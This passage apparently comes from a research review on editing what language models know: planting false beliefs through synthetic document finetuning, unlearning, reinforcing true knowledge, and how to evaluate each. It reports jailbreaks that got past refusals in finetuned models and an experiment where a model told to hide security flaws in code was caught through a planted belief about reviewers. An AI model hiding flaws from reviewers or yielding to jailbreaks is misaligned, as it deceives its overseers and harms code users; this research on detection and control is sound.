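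The finetuned models still refused direct requests, but after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, they almost always gave the false information. A second jailbreak failed on the original model but worked on the finetuned ones, which gave the false information every time. The finetuning may therefore have weakened the refusals even as it made the answers useless. The score on a test of refusing harmful requests also fell, from 0.96 to 0.90. General abilities barely changed, and the models trained on false accounts of ricin and methamphetamine scored no lower in college chemistry.

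Wang and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the true information back. They also leave open whether users could find the errors by cross-checking answers, whether a model with search tools would correct itself, and how reliable the model remains on nearby harmless topics. Their experiment shows that inserted false answers can take priority under two jailbreaks, but not that the true knowledge was deleted. In Deeb and Roger's test, facts covered by wrong answers came back as readily as facts deleted in other ways.

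O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar idea on a larger scale. They had a language model rewrite scientific documents with false information and added the results to the last phase of pretraining. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better on the tests. Each document was also rewritten separately, so together they may not have given one consistent false account, which Wang and colleagues' procedure is designed to provide.

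SDF can also help catch a misaligned model. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in code and inserted the false claim that human reviewers skip any code marked with a certain comment. The model sometimes added the comment, which would help a reviewer find the flaws. It did so even though it recognised the claim as false when asked to compare it with the truth. For this use, the claim only has to influence the model's behaviour. But stating the claim in the system prompt also worked, so the experiment didn't require SDF.

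Inserting false beliefs also raises questions of honesty. Wang and colleagues note that current models often express discomfort at the idea, and that nobody knows whether such preferences deserve moral weight. Models that come to expect false beliefs to be inserted may also stop trusting what people tell them. This could matter because, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains, developers may one day want to make honest offers to advanced AI systems, and a system has little reason to trust developers who control what it sees and believes.

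Wang and colleagues recommend caution in using SDF outside research. They also recommend telling a deployed model that it has undergone SDF, without revealing which claims are false. The insertion might still work, since such a warning only slightly weakened the false beliefs in tests. One of the researchers compares the warning to a virology professor announcing on the first day that the course will contain some errors. Critics answer that finetuning is one of the few channels a model could otherwise trust, and that the model would learn from the warning that even this channel is unreliable.

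Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* takes a middle position. It accepts some deception, for example to check that an AI is keeping its side of a deal, provided that developers stay honest in negotiations. It also suggests telling some copies of the AI about the deception so that they can object. However, the model must be able to tell which situation it is in, because a deployed model that suspects a test may not believe an honest offer.

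### Reinforcing what a model already knows

Developers may also want a model to hold onto true or desirable knowledge, such as correct medical advice or the principles that should guide its behaviour. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it trains Claude on synthetic documents in line with its constitution, which states those principles. Training on these documents, training on good example responses, and reinforcement learning each helped reduce misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar tests. This result doesn't show the effect of strengthening alone, because the documents may have taught Claude new principles as well as reinforcing ones it already had.

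Practicing some facts can help or hurt a model's recall of facts outside the training data. If practice suppresses weakly known facts, as Kaplan and colleagues found, a developer who trains a model to recall common drug interactions could make it worse at recalling rare ones, which may matter more to a patient.

Strengthening a true fact might protect it from deletion or from a false insertion, but this is an assumption that nobody appears to have tested directly.

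Reinforcing useful knowledge with a retain loss can also help a model keep it during a deletion. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also made it unlearn that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The paper's remedy, Disruption Masking, is meant to prevent such damage by changing a weight only when the gradients for unlearning and retaining have the same sign.

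### Matching the test to the change

Evaluators should test a deletion with Deeb and Roger's test of whether independent facts return. The experiments on SGTM, GRAM and distillation measured how quickly a model relearns a whole subject, which helps estimate an attacker's effort. But the finetuning text itself teaches the subject, so the result means little without a comparison to a model trained on filtered data.

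For an insertion, the evaluator should check whether the model uses the claim in indirect tasks and keeps it when challenged. Wang and colleagues suggest a harder test, which an insertion passes only if even finetuning can't teach the model to tell inserted claims from true ones. A developer could insert 100 false claims, train the model to reject 50 of them, and see whether it then rejects the other 50. If it does, the model still has some way of telling which claims were inserted.

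For strengthening, the evaluator should ask about the fact in wordings that the training didn't use, and test other facts left out of the training. These should include facts the model knows only weakly, because testing only the facts it knows well would have missed most of the damage that Kaplan and colleagues found.

Suppose SDF leads a model to plan tours of Paris around the Space Needle and to defend that location in a debate. The insertion has passed its test, but the weights may still store the true location, Seattle. To find out, the developer would have to teach the model false locations for many landmarks and run the recovery test for deletion on them.

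A model that never saw the Space Needle's location in training would easily pass that recovery test. But it has no competing belief about the location, so if the prompt gives "Seattle" as the answer, the model will probably use it. Passing a deletion test therefore doesn't show that a model would resist correct information, as it must for an inserted false belief to persist.

The tests for strengthening don't measure durability either. Two models that give "Seattle" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999 both answer correctly, and both may keep their other knowledge, but these results don't show whether the second is harder to edit. If training on some facts improves a model's recall of others, that counts as a success for strengthening, but after a deletion it means that the other facts were still in the model.
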